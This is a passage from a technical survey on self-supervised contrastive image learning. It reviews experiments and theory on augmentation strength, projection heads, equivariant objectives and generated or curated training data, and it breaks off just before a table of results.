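The training and test images also match better when both show single objects, which could explain part of the reversal. Purushwalkam and Gupta therefore made another test from full photographs that contained a table or a chair but not both. Training on cut-out objects still scored higher, at 74.92 against 73.64. This supports their explanation, but the difference is small, so the match between training and test images may account for much of the larger gap.

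They also measured invariance in encoders trained on all of ImageNet. For each class, they picked the ten features that respond most consistently to it and measured how often these respond when something about an object changes. When another object partly hid the target, MoCo scored 84.19 and a network trained with labels scored 80.89. When the viewpoint changed, MoCo scored 85.15 and the network trained with labels scored 89.54. Cropping imitates a partly hidden object, but it cannot show the object from a new viewpoint.

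### Gains for some classes and losses for others

Bendidi, Bardes and colleagues (2023), in *No Free Lunch in Self Supervised Representation Learning*, trained encoders on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 100 ImageNet classes, varying the strength or probability of one transformation at a time. They repeated each CIFAR run five times and each ImageNet run three times. Overall accuracy stayed fairly constant across a range of settings, but the accuracy of many individual classes changed considerably.

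In one example, smaller crops improved recognition of caterpillars but worsened recognition of crocodiles. Bendidi and colleagues suggest that small crops make the network more likely to learn texture, which is distinctive in caterpillars. Choosing the crop size by overall accuracy would hide this trade-off, because a gain for one class can cancel a loss for another.

To find out how common such conflicts are, they used 20 settings of each transformation and five training methods. They counted a class as conflicted if its accuracy correlated negatively with that of at least one other class, with a coefficient below −0.3 and a p-value below 0.05 on any of three types of correlation. The share of conflicted classes was higher in CIFAR-100 than in CIFAR-10, and changes of hue affected a considerable number of CIFAR-100 classes.

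This count is weaker evidence than the individual examples, because chance alone could make conflicts look more common in CIFAR-100 than in CIFAR-10. Each CIFAR-100 class has 99 possible partners, while each CIFAR-10 class has nine. If the classes were unrelated and the tests independent, an ordinary two-sided test would find a negative correlation by chance for about 2.5% of the pairs. About 92% of CIFAR-100 classes would then have at least one such partner, compared with about 20% of CIFAR-10 classes.

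Bendidi and colleagues also showed that the choice of augmentations can change what the features represent. They trained the same network twice on MNIST digits. A linear probe classified 99.6% of digits correctly after training with padding, inverted colours, rotations and crops, but only 62.1% after training with vertical flips, rotations, crops and random erasing. The features from the second run still formed fairly distinct clusters, but these seemed to reflect line thickness and the flow of the writing. The silhouette score, which measures the separation of clusters without labels, fell only from 0.87 to 0.66, while agreement between the clusters and the digits fell from 0.83 to 0.37, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Well-separated clusters therefore do not guarantee that the features suit a particular task.

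### When two features compete

Colour distortion helps SimCLR because the network can otherwise match views by colour instead of object type. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) calls this problem feature suppression. Ordinary augmentations may not solve it, because they cannot change every feature that makes matching easy. The paper therefore introduces datasets with known competing features. One places handwritten digits over ImageNet photographs and varies how many different digits appear. Another combines digits of different sizes, and a third adds random bits to the colour channels.

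A calculation shows why even a few bits could matter. Suppose both views of a photograph carry the same random bits, and a batch contains 8,192 photographs. A network that ignores both the bits and the picture has a loss of about 9.7. If it uses only 10 bits and its scores can take any value, the loss falls to about 2.8, because on average eight other photographs have the same bits. With 20 bits, such matches are rare and the loss is about 0.01, so using the picture as well could barely reduce it further.

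The eigenvalue account predicts the same problem. Bits that never change between views have eigenvalue 1, and so does any function of them. Seven bits allow 128 independent functions, enough to fill SimCLR's 128 outputs. In Saunshi and colleagues' experiment, identifying pixels made the features of two architectures almost useless, which shows that this can happen in practice. But ResNet-18 did not use the pixels, so a feature's eigenvalue alone doesn't determine whether a network learns it.

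*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) models each input as determined by several hidden features, such as shape, colour and texture. An encoder suppresses shape if it spreads its outputs over the sphere in the same way for every shape, and distinguishes shape if it maps each shape to its own region. The paper proves that, for any one feature, some encoder suppresses it and another distinguishes it, and that both reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss. A researcher therefore cannot infer from a low loss which features the encoder has learned.

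The choice of negatives can change which features the encoder learns. If the positive partner and all the negatives have the same shape, the encoder cannot use shape to find the partner and has to use something else, such as colour. The eigenvalue theorems assume that negatives are drawn at random, so they don't describe this kind of training.

### When strong augmentation removes whole dimensions

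Suppression replaces one feature with another, whereas dimensional collapse leaves some of the network's outputs unused. In a simplified form of Jing and colleagues' analysis of a linear network, the weight $w$ along one direction of the data changes during training according to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = (s-a)\,w,$$

where $s$ measures how much different images vary along that direction and $a$ how much the augmentation varies it. The loss pushes different images apart in proportion to $s$ and pulls views of the same image together in proportion to $a$. If $s = 1$ and $a = 0.5$, the weight grows. If $a = 1.5$, it shrinks exponentially, and by $t = 10$ less than 1% of it is left.

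The eigenvalue account predicts a different outcome in the same situation. If $s$ and $a$ are variances, the correlation between two views along that direction is $s/(s+a)$, which is 0.4 when $s = 1$ and $a = 1.5$. Among linear functions, this direction would rank below more stable ones, but an encoder with enough outputs would still include it. In Jing and colleagues' analysis, the direction disappears even when there are enough outputs. Strong augmentation can therefore remove more than the ranking of eigenfunctions implies. However, Jing and colleagues measured collapse after the projection head, so the features that a probe uses may have lost less.

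### Distance from the class average

Another way to judge an augmentation is the gap that *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* measures between an image's average features and those of its class. Written out, this prototype representation bias is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\bar{x}}\left\lVert \mathbb{E}\left[f(x') \mid y(\bar{x})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(x) \mid \bar{x}\right]\right\rVert,$$

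where $x$ is a view of $\bar{x}$ and $x'$ is a view of any image in the same class.

The experiment trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs with each of six sets of augmentations: the default set, the default without blur, the default without colour distortion, and the default plus one of cutout (which hides part of the image), rotation or noise. The default set gave the smallest distance and the highest accuracy. A smaller distance generally went with higher accuracy.

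However, the experiment didn't measure quite what the definition describes. It compared a single view of each image with a single view of another image in its class and averaged the distances over the dataset, so the estimate also includes variation among views. For example, if every view independently gets a feature value of 0 or 1 with equal probability, each image's average is 0.5 and the true distance between averages is zero, but the estimate would be 0.5. An augmentation that makes views more variable can therefore raise the estimate without moving an image's average away from its class.

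A small distance also does not guarantee good features, because a completely collapsed encoder has a distance of zero. The measure is useful only for comparing encoders that keep different classes apart. It is not surprising that the default set did best, since Chen and colleagues had tested augmentations by their accuracy on the same ImageNet classes.

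## Experiments on keeping information that augmentation removes

The eigenfunction theorems describe the output on which the loss acts, but researchers usually discard the projection head that produces this output and use features from the encoder before it. These features often retain some of the information that the loss removes from the output. Several methods change the loss to try to make the encoder retain this information more reliably.

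### What the projection head allows

In the example of red and blue circles and squares, suppose the encoder gives each view one number for shape and one for colour, and the head passes on only the shape. A linear probe on the encoder's features can still recover colour, but the loss would be the same if the encoder had dropped it, because the loss depends only on the head's output. Whether the encoder keeps colour therefore depends on the architecture and on how training happens to go.

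In 2020, Chen and colleagues found that giving SimCLR a head with one hidden layer raised ImageNet accuracy by more than 10 points over having no head, and by about 3 points over a linear head. The features before the head were also more than 10 points better than those after it. To find out what the head removes, they trained small nonlinear classifiers to identify how a view had changed. For the bottom three rows of the table, they added the transformation in question to the training augmentations:

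| What the classifier identifies | Chance | Before the head | After the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Which of four rotations | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or noisy | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or edge-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

Accuracy at predicting rotation after the head is close to chance, as the theory predicts for a function with eigenvalue 0. Accuracy is far higher with the encoder's features, even though training discouraged features that depend on rotation. The colour test is less informative because it only checks whether a view has any colour. A high score therefore does not show that the features distinguish red from yellow.

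### Which layers to discard

In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) fitted linear probes to the encoder's output and to every layer of the head. With self-supervised methods, probes on the encoder's output scored up to 30 points higher on ImageNet than probes on the head's last layer. With a network trained on labels, probes on the last layer scored higher.

They suspected that the difference arises because positive pairs train the network for something other than the later task. To test this, they kept SimCLR's loss but formed positive pairs from different images of the same class. The head's output then gave much higher ImageNet accuracy than the encoder's. Pairing each image with its nearest neighbour in a pretrained network's features, which needs no labels, also narrowed the gap on several tasks. Only the choice of pairs changed, so these results are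 good evidence for their explanation.

The best layer also depends on the task. With ordinary SimCLR, the encoder's output was best for ImageNet, but the first layer of the head was best for satellite images and for ImageNet with 1% of the labels. In rendered scenes, an object's rotation was easiest to read from the encoder's last block, and the spotlight's hue from the block before that. A low probe score at the usual layer is therefore weak evidence that the network has lost information about a property altogether.

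### Why the encoder keeps more than the head

One explanation is that differences between features grow with depth. Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* that linear models trained with a contrastive loss weight features more unequally in deeper layers. For example, if shape and colour start equal and each layer multiplies shape by 0.9 and colour by 0.2, shape is 4.5 times as large as colour after one layer and about 20 times as large after two. Colour is still present, but a probe needs larger weights to use it after each layer.

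Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, use mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $Z_1$ be the encoder's features, $Z_2$ the head's output, $R$ the contrastive target and $Y$ the label of the later task. They prove that

$$I(Z_1;R) - I(Z_1;Z_2) + I(R;Y) \;\le\; I(Y;Z_1) \;\le\; I(Y;Z_2) + H(Z_1 \mid Z_2),$$

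where $H(Z_1 \mid Z_2)$ is the uncertainty about the encoder's features that remains once the head's output is known. By the upper bound, the encoder can know more about the label than the head does only to the extent that the head discards something. If the head passes on shape and drops colour, the encoder may hold one extra bit.

The lower bound on the encoder's information about the label is higher when the head passes on only what the contrastive task needs. Suppose the head's output shares 6 bits with the encoder's features, 5 of which concern the contrastive target, and the target shares 3 bits with the label. The encoder then holds at least 5 − 6 + 3 = 2 bits about the label. If the head drops the one bit that doesn't concern the target, the lower bound rises to 3 bits.

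However, $I(Z_1;R)$ never exceeds $I(Z_1;Z_2)$, so the guarantee can't exceed $I(R;Y)$. If the label is a property that the augmentation randomises, such as a view's rotation, the contrastive target contains no information about it, so the guarantee is zero or less. The theorem allows the encoder to keep rotation but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Ouyang and colleagues tested their principle with heads that discard more information. A head that keeps only a few active features raised SimCLR's accuracy from 58.1% to 62.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 67.4% to 68.5% on 100 ImageNet classes. Discarding too much lowered accuracy again. These tests measured object classification, so they don't show whether such heads also help the encoder keep information about colour or rotation.

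*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) examines how the projection head removes differences between views. It proves that if small changes in an augmentation don't affect the head's output, the head must map to zero the direction in which those changes move the encoder's features. The proof doesn't establish that the features move at all, since an invariant encoder would satisfy the result trivially.

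In a SimCLR network trained on CIFAR-10, the mean squared spread of an image's rotated copies was about 22 times smaller after the projection head than before it. Most of this was general shrinkage, because distances between copies of one image fell by a factor of 4.8 and distances between classes fell by a factor of 3.9. Relative to the distances between classes, the copies were only about 1.2 times closer together, and this ratio varied widely between images.

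Chaudhry also tests whether the head erases information or only makes it harder to read. A linear probe's accuracy fell from 52.3% before the head to 37.6% after it, and a nonlinear probe's fell from 55.5% to 43.6%. The nonlinear probe lost slightly less, which suggests that the head leaves some information in a form that a linear probe can't read. But most of the drop remained, so a more powerful probe is a poor substitute for using an earlier layer.

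The head can make a relation between objects much easier to extract than it is from the encoder's output, although it can't add information about an image. Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026), in *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, cut objects out of their surroundings and compared the similarity of their features with how often the objects appear together in photographs. For DINO, a self-distillation method, the rank correlation was 0.09 at the encoder's output and 0.33 at a layer inside the head. Heads also matched human judgements of similarity between categories better than encoders did. A likely cause is that random crops pair different objects from one scene, as with Purushwalkam and Gupta's sofas and tables.

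### Separate spaces for separate augmentations

A projection head protects some information by accident. In leave-one-out contrastive learning (LooC), Xiao and colleagues give the network a reason to keep particular properties. With rotation and colour as the chosen augmentations, each training step makes four views of a photograph:

- a query, with random rotation and colour
- key 0, with new rotation and new colour
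- key 1, with the query's rotation and new colour
- key 2, with the query's colour and new rotation

Three heads share one encoder. The first learns to ignore both augmentations by matching the query to key 0 among views of other photographs. The second must match the query to key 1, with keys 0 and 2 as additional negatives, and the third does the same for key 2. For $n$ augmentations, the loss in space $i$ is

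$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log\frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_{i,i}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=0}^{n}\exp(q_i^\top k_{i,j}/\tau) + \sum_{k^-}\exp(q_i^\top k^-/\tau)},$$

where $q_i$ and $k_{i,j}$ are the outputs of head $i$ for the query and key $j$, and $k^-$ runs over other photographs. The full loss averages this over all the spaces, including the invariant one.

The negatives from the same photograph are crucial. Giving both views the same rotation did little on its own to help MoCo retain rotation information. In LooC's rotation space, these negatives show the same object as the right key, so the network has to use the angle to tell them apart. A probe on LooC's features predicted the rotation correctly 65.2% of the time, compared with 61.1% for MoCo trained without rotation. Its accuracy on objects was 80.2%, slightly below the 81.0% for the same MoCo model.

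A larger version, LooC++, gives each space its own final block of layers and joins their features. Much of its advantage on other tasks comes from the extra layers and augmentations, as a comparison with rotation, colour and texture changes shows:

| Training | 100 ImageNet classes | iNaturalist species |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo, usual augmentations | 81.0% | 36.2% |
| MoCo, all augmentations | 77.9% | 39.5% |
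| LooC, all augmentations | 78.5% | 41.7% |
| MoCo, all augmentations and extra blocks | 80.8% | 43.4% |
| LooC++, all augmentations | 82.2% | 45.9% |

On species classification, LooC++ scores 9.7 points higher than ordinary MoCo, but only 2.5 points higher than MoCo with the same augmentations and extra blocks. Ordinary classification falls by 2.5 points with the single shared set of features and rises by 1.2 with the joined features.

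Users must choose in advance which augmentations get a space, but they don't need to know which will matter, because a probe can learn how to weight the spaces. The method can't protect a property that no chosen augmentation isolates. After training on all of ImageNet, LooC++ scored 51.2% on species and MoCo 47.8%. The advantage therefore holds with a larger training set, though this comparison lacks the control with extra blocks. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) applies the same idea to music, with one fully invariant head and another for each augmentation whose effects should remain detectable.

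### Predicting the augmentation

Another approach is to make the encoder's features reveal which augmentation produced a view. Dangovski, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Equivariant Contrastive Learning*, start from the definition of equivariance. An encoder $f$ is equivariant if transforming the input changes the features in a fixed way:

$$f(T_g(x)) = T'_g(f(x)).$$

Here $T_g$ might rotate an image by 90 degrees, and $T'_g$ is the corresponding change to the features. Invariance is the special case in which $T'_g$ leaves the features unchanged.

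The method leaves rotation out of the contrastive views. It takes an additional small crop of each image, applies the other augmentations and rotates the crop to each of four angles. A second head predicts the angle from the encoder's features. The total loss is the contrastive loss plus $\lambda$ times the angle-prediction loss, with $\lambda = 0.4$ on CIFAR-10. This encourages the encoder to keep information about orientation while ignoring colour and cropping, although predicting the angle correctly does not guarantee exact equivariance.

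On CIFAR-10, training SimCLR to also predict rotation raised its accuracy from 92.0% to 94.1%. Adding rotation to the contrastive augmentations instead lowered it to 86.3%. When half of the features were made sensitive to rotation and the other half invariant, accuracy was 91.3%, lower than with sensitivity alone.

The test was to name objects in upright images, which doesn't require knowing the angle. The improvement probably comes from what the network must learn in order to judge which way up a dog or a lorry is. The result is therefore only indirect evidence that the method preserves information for tasks that need it.

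The user also has to choose which transformation the features should be sensitive to. In another series of CIFAR-10 tests, features did better when they were sensitive to rotation, vertical flips, blur or inverted colours, but invariance was better for horizontal flips and greyscale. Dangovski and colleagues acknowledge that the features may work best for one particular task. A user who doesn't know the later task has no labelled test to guide this choice.

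The gains are smaller on ImageNet with a larger encoder:

| Passes through ImageNet | SimCLR | With rotation prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67.3% | 68.3% |
| 200 | 69.7% | 70.5% |
| 300 | 70.6% | 71.5% |
| 800 | 71.9% | 72.5% |

Ordinary classification thus pays no price here, but the benefit after the longest training is little more than half a point.

Other methods reverse the prediction. *EquiMod* (2022) trains a small network to predict how far an augmentation moves the features, given the augmentation's settings. *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (2025) likewise adds a predicted shift to the original's features, then uses InfoNCE to match the result to the features of the augmented view. If the augmentation doesn't change the features, the correct prediction is no shift, so these methods can still learn invariant features unless another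 part of the training prevents it.

### Choosing invariances at test time

The methods so far fix the treatment of each augmentation during training. *In-Context Symmetries* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ContextSSL, which allows the treatment to change after training. The method puts a transformer after the encoder and gives it a context, which is a series of examples that each contain an input, the settings of a transformation and the transformed input. The features become sensitive to rotation if the context includes the rotation settings, and less sensitive if zeros replace those settings.

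The method nearly failed because the transformer could take two shortcuts. It could match pairs by their position in the context instead of by their images, so Gupta and colleagues hide each item's partner and a random 90% of the earlier examples. It could also ignore the settings and become invariant to every transformation, so they train an additional predictor to recover the transformation.

They compared several methods on 3DIEBench, a collection of rendered objects with known rotation and colour. The equivariant methods in the table trained on both properties. The middle columns give $R^2$, the share of variation that a predictor explains:

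| Method | Rotation | Colour | Object class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.506 | 0.148 | 85.3% |
| EquiMod | 0.512 | 0.097 | 82.4% |
| SEN | 0.585 | 0.932 | 80.7% |
| SIE | 0.629 | 0.973 | 71.0% |
| ContextSSL, no context | 0.734 | 0.908 | 80.4% |
| ContextSSL, rotation context | 0.744 | 0.046 | 80.4% |
| ContextSSL, colour context | 0.344 | 0.986 | 80.4% |

EquiMod was hardly better than SimCLR at keeping either property. SIE kept both but lost 14 points on object class. ContextSSL's features predicted both properties well even without a context, so the context mostly serves to remove the property that the user doesn't want. Removing it could help a probe trained on few labels, which might otherwise rely on irrelevant information.

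ContextSSL was almost five points behind SimCLR on object class, but its transformer may account for much of the gap. SimCLR with the same transformer scored 83.4% without context and 81.0% with it. On CIFAR-10, ContextSSL scored 88.5% and SimCLR 89.1%. Context had a weaker effect there, since a long context for cropping reduced $R^2$ for blur only from 0.920 to 0.694.

Users of ContextSSL don't have to retrain the network for each task or know the task before training. But when they build the context, they have to know which property matters, and training must have included a transformation that changes that property. Rotation and colour of rendered objects meet these conditions easily. It is less clear what context would bring out an early sign of disease in a scan.

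### Fairer comparisons and larger models

Comparisons between these methods can mislead when some use more views of each image, since extra views alone might raise accuracy. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) therefore compared methods using exactly two views each. Under this limit, several equivariant additions to MoCo-v3, a later version of MoCo, lowered its ImageNet accuracy, while the paper's own method raised it by 0.84 points. That method applies the equivariance loss to a middle layer of the encoder, where the loss worked best, and applies only the usual invariant loss to the final layer. This fits the finding of Bordes and colleagues that different layers suit different properties.

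Results also depend on the choice of probe. *EquiCaps* (2025) tests invariant and equivariant methods under a common protocol, using a linear probe for object class but a three-layer network for rotation and translation. Its rotation and translation scores therefore don't show how well a linear probe could predict either one.

Results on natural images also differ from those on rendered objects. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) found that SIE did poorly at classifying natural images. The paper instead added equivariant features to two strong self-distillation methods, iBOT and DINOv2. The DINOv2 version beat its baseline on several tasks that depend on position, with especially large gains on video, but only matched it at detecting objects in COCO scenes.

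These results suggest that keeping more information can still help strong models, at least when the task needs it. They don't show how the benefit changes with model size, because the experiments also differ in data, architecture and training. *Contrastive Learning Via Equivariant Representation* (2024) reports that its equivariant method makes training with complex augmentations more stable, particularly for small encoders. Larger encoders may therefore benefit less from the method, though stability is only one possible benefit.

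## Experiments with more data and with generated data

The experiments so far changed the augmentation or the loss but mostly kept the original images fixed. The best augmentation may be different when there are more originals or they come from another source. Generative models make this easy to test, because they can produce as many extra images as an experiment needs.

### A million generated images

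In *Do Generated Data Always Help Contrastive Learning?*, Wang, Zhang and Wang (2024) used a diffusion model trained only on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 to generate a million more. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. They trained SimCLR on the real and generated images together, with the usual augmentations, and linear probe accuracy fell from 91.33% to 90.27%.

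A better generator removed the harm but brought no benefit. The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images in a pretrained network's features. A lower FID is better. A second diffusion model, with an FID of 1.94 compared with 3.04 for the first, gave 91.35%. FID is only a rough guide, since images from another type of generator, with an FID of 2.50, gave just 90.06%.

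Wang and colleagues then made two changes, which they call adaptive inflation (AdaInf). They counted each real image ten times and weakened the augmentation by using larger crops and milder, less frequent colour distortion. With the better diffusion model, accuracy rose to 93.57% after the same 100,000 training steps. It reached 94.70% after 500,000 steps, partly because of the longer training. At 100,000 steps, counting real images ten times raised accuracy by 0.57 points on its own, and weaker augmentation raised it by 1.86.

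Results on other datasets were similar, with averages over three runs:

| Dataset | Real images only | Generated images added | AdaInf |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.56% | 91.38% | 93.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.81% | 65.52% | 69.60% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 47.21% | 41.03% | 48.36% |

The large drop on Tiny ImageNet fits the poor quality of its generated images, which had an FID of 18.61. But images of similar quality helped when only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images were available. A generator trained on those images had an FID of 18.27, and adding its output raised accuracy from 74.83% to 76.95%, while AdaInf raised it to 79.15%. Extra variety may help more when real images are scarce. Short training may also have contributed, since these runs lasted only 10,000 steps and, in a separate test, generated images tended to help in short training and hurt in long training.

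### Weaker augmentation for larger datasets

The smallest crop that the augmentation allows is a convenient measure of its strength. SimCLR's default is 8% of the image's area. Wang and colleagues varied this minimum for CIFAR-10 training sets of four sizes, and the best value rose with the amount of data:

| Training images | Best minimum crop |
|---|---|
| 25,000 real | 2% |
| 50,000 real | 8% |
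| 50,000 real and 100,000 generated | 20% |
| 50,000 real and 1,000,000 generated | 30% |

The trend also holds without generated images. On 100 ImageNet classes, a minimum of 8% gave higher accuracy than 4% (72.76% against 71.26%), but with a tenth of the photographs, 4% was better (47.24% against 45.34%).

A second comparison shows that the same change can hurt one training set and help another. In the right-hand column, each real image counts ten times:

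| Minimum crop | Colour distortion | Real images only | With a million generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Standard | 91.33% | 91.92% |
| 20% | Standard | 90.81% | 92.98% |
| 30% | Standard | 88.27% | 92.68% |
| 20% | Half as strong and half as frequent | 90.96% | 93.57% |

With this weighting, the best minimum was 20% instead of 30%. Repeating the real images makes the training set less varied, so it makes sense that the best augmentation is somewhat stronger.

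The benefit of weaker augmentation also depends on the training method. Weakening the augmentation raised the accuracy of MoCo and Barlow Twins on the enlarged dataset by more than a point, but not that of BYOL, a self-distillation method. Wang and colleagues suggest that BYOL's augmentations may need to be weakened in a different way.

### A bound with a term for generated images

To explain these results, Wang and colleagues extend the theorem of HaoChen and colleagues to training data that differ from the test data. Let $P_d$ be the distribution of real originals, $P_g$ that of generated ones, and $\beta$ the share of real images in training. For the best encoder with $k$ features, the linear probe error on real images satisfies

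$$\mathcal{E}(f) \le \frac{8\alpha}{\lambda_{k+1}} + 16\alpha + 2(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{TV}(P_d,P_g).$$

The labelling error $\alpha$ usually grows as augmentation gets stronger. The eigenvalue $\lambda_{k+1}$ of the graph's Laplacian is larger when the graph is better connected. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of images. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no images in common.

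With 50,000 real and a million generated images, $\beta$ is 50,000/1,050,000, or about 0.048. If each real image counts ten times, $\beta$ is 500,000/1,500,000, or about 0.33. The factor multiplying the distance then falls from about 1.90 to 1.33.

The proof has two steps. The training distribution is $P_t = \beta P_d + (1-\beta)P_g$, so

$$P_t - P_d = (1-\beta)(P_g - P_d),$$

and the distance from the training distribution to the real one is $(1-\beta)$ times the distance from the generated one. HaoChen and colleagues' theorem bounds the error on the training distribution, which gives the two terms with $\alpha$. Moving to real images adds at most twice the distance between $P_t$ and $P_d$. The factor of 2 is unnecessary, because the probability of an error cannot differ between two distributions by more than their total variation distance.

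The distance term would be smallest with no generated images, so any benefit from them has to come through $\lambda_{k+1}$. The argument is that extra original images fill gaps between existing ones, which makes the graph better connected without increasing the labelling error. A weaker augmentation then creates enough links and causes fewer labelling errors. With few originals, strong augmentation is worth the extra labelling errors because the graph would otherwise split into disconnected parts.

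The claim about the labelling error holds only if generated images show their class as clearly as real ones do. The theorem defines $\alpha$ over real images, but the proof uses its average over the whole training mixture, so a generator that produces ambiguous animals would raise that average.

The argument for better connectivity is also incomplete. It relies on a theorem that bounds how much connectivity a graph loses when links are deleted at random, but does not prove that it loses any. Leaving out an original also differs from deleting random links, because it removes every link that only that original creates. Simulations give more direct support. Wang and colleagues drew points from two overlapping clouds, one per class, and used random noise as the augmentation. More points and stronger noise each raised $\lambda_{k+1}$, only stronger noise raised $\alpha$, and the best noise level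 fell as the number of points grew.

For photographs, the bound indicates the direction of each effect but not its size. The best possible detector of generated images, tested on equal numbers of real and generated ones, is right with probability $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, so if some detector is right 90% of the time, TV is at least 0.8. Even with $\beta = 0.33$, the term containing TV then exceeds 1, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 1.

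### Unlike views and unlike originals

The bound penalizes the distance between generated and real originals, but not the distance between views and originals. Views that differ greatly from their originals can raise the bound only through $\alpha$ or $\lambda_{k+1}$, and renaming the views one-to-one changes neither.

The difference arises because a probe that votes over views receives the same kind of view in training and testing, whereas strange generated originals occur only in training. What the encoder learns about them may therefore be useless in testing.

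The four coloured shapes show how generated images can displace a useful feature. Suppose half of the training originals are generated, and the generator produces only green triangles, which never share a view with the other images. The function that separates triangles from everything else has eigenvalue 1, while the function that separates circles from squares among the real images has eigenvalue 0.81. An encoder with two features then learns the constant function and the triangle function. A probe can no longer tell circles from squares, although the augmentation of the real images has not changed. An encoder with a third feature would learn to separate them again.

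Images from good generators differ less from real ones, but faint traces of the generation process could have a similar effect. If these traces survive the augmentation, a function that detects them hardly changes between views and so has an eigenvalue near 1. An encoder with hundreds of features loses little by using one for this function, but generated images could use up more features if they vary in many ways that real images do not.

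### Choosing real originals

The source of real images matters too. The strongest evidence comes from *DINOv3* (2025), which describes a self-distillation model with 6.7 billion parameters. Its developers started from about 17 billion images posted on Instagram and tried two ways of selecting from them. One groups images by similarity and samples evenly from the groups, so that common subjects do not dominate. The other retrieves images that resemble those in chosen datasets. They trained a model on each selection, on the raw images, and on a mixture of both selections and public datasets, for 200,000 steps each:

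| Training images | ImageNet | Species (iNaturalist 2021) | Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 84.8 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Sampled evenly from groups | 85.4 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieved by similarity | 86.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Full mixture | 87.2 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

The raw pool is the largest but gives the worst results on all three tasks. Selection matters little for ImageNet but much more for species and landmarks, perhaps because rare plants and buildings are a tiny fraction of what people post. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from balance and how much from similarity to the test data, because the retrieved images resemble datasets chosen for their relevance to later tasks and the mixture contains ImageNet.

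Data selection can also pass on an earlier model's invariances. The grouping used features from DINOv2, the previous model. If DINOv2's augmentations removed some property from those features, the grouping could hardly balance the new dataset for that property.

Training on a small set of relevant images can work as well as training on a very large general set. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) trained encoders on 11,000 galaxy images with their method's default settings, then classified the galaxies into ten types. Their encoders did better than DINOv2 and DINOv3, which had learned from ordinary photographs. The advantage was small with one labelled galaxy per type, where their best small encoder scored 31.08% and a small DINOv3 model scored 30.17%.

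### Generated views

A generator can also supply the views themselves. For example, one can give a text-to-image model the same caption twice, with different random noise, and use the two images as a positive pair. Wang and colleagues cite work by Jahanian and colleagues (2022) and Tian and colleagues (2023) in which contrastive learning from generated images alone performed about as well as learning from real ones. They add that such methods often need a sampling process designed for the particular problem, which can take substantial resources.

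The theory applies to pairs of images generated from the same caption, with the caption in place of the original image. Arora and colleagues assume that the two members of a pair are independent given their hidden class. This is implausible for two crops of one photograph, but it holds by construction for two images generated separately from one caption, if the caption is treated as the class. Their guarantee then applies to telling captions apart, which is more useful than telling photographs apart, at least if the captions describe the features that the later task depends on.

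The choice of captions plays the same role as the choice of augmentation. If the caption is "a car", the two images will often show cars of different colours, so colour gets a small eigenvalue. With "a red car", colour stays the same within a pair and the features can keep it. Properties that captions rarely mention, such as an object's exact position, may be lost from the features, as may properties that crops and colour distortion change. The generator also causes labelling errors when its images don't match part of the caption, and the distance between generated and real images matters again when the encoder is used on photographs.

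### Training with crops alone

If more data reduces the need for strong augmentation, a very large dataset might need hardly any. Feigin and colleagues cite earlier findings that extra data help more than extra augmentations. In their most extreme example, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024) used cropping as the only augmentation and, with enough data, still obtained features that matched the best available.

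This seems to conflict with the SimCLR experiments, in which a network trained only on crops could match views by their colours. It is also unexpected under the eigenvalue account, because the eigenvalues of the full graph depend on the distribution of images, not on the size of the training set. With crops alone, average blueness has an eigenvalue near 1 whether there are a million photographs or a billion.

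One possible explanation is that large encoders can learn more functions, so they can keep colour without losing shape. DINOv3 has 4,096 features, whereas SimCLR's loss acted on only 128 outputs. Longer training and more careful optimisation also contribute to results at this scale, so the amount of data may not fully explain them.

Masking is another likely reason. Many recent models hide part of a view and train the network to predict the features of the hidden part. In half of DINOv3's large crops, training hides between 10% and 50% of the 256 patches. The network has to predict the teacher's features for each hidden patch from the visible ones. A colour histogram of the whole crop helps little, because a patch of sky and a patch of a bird's wing need different predictions. Training may therefore still strongly favour learning about objects, even without colour distortion.

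Masking alone produces worse linear features than masking combined with matching views. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained the same large transformer on ImageNet with each approach. A masked autoencoder, which reconstructs the pixels of hidden patches, reached a linear probe accuracy of 60.28% after about 160 passes through the data. DINOv3, which combines masking with matching views, reached 83.40% after about 200 passes. The methods' different losses probably account for part of the gap, because a pixel loss rewards features that help predict pixel values, whether or not they help identify the object.

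The number and size of the crops matter as well. Balestriero and LeCun make several large "global" and small "local" crops of each image. With outputs $z_1, \dots, z_V$ for the $V$ views, and $\mu$ the average output of the global ones, their loss contains the term

$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\lVert \mu - z_v\rVert^2,$$

which pulls every view towards the global average. A second term prevents collapse by pushing the outputs towards a Gaussian distribution that is equally wide in all directions. They trained a large transformer on ImageNet for 100 passes with different numbers of views:

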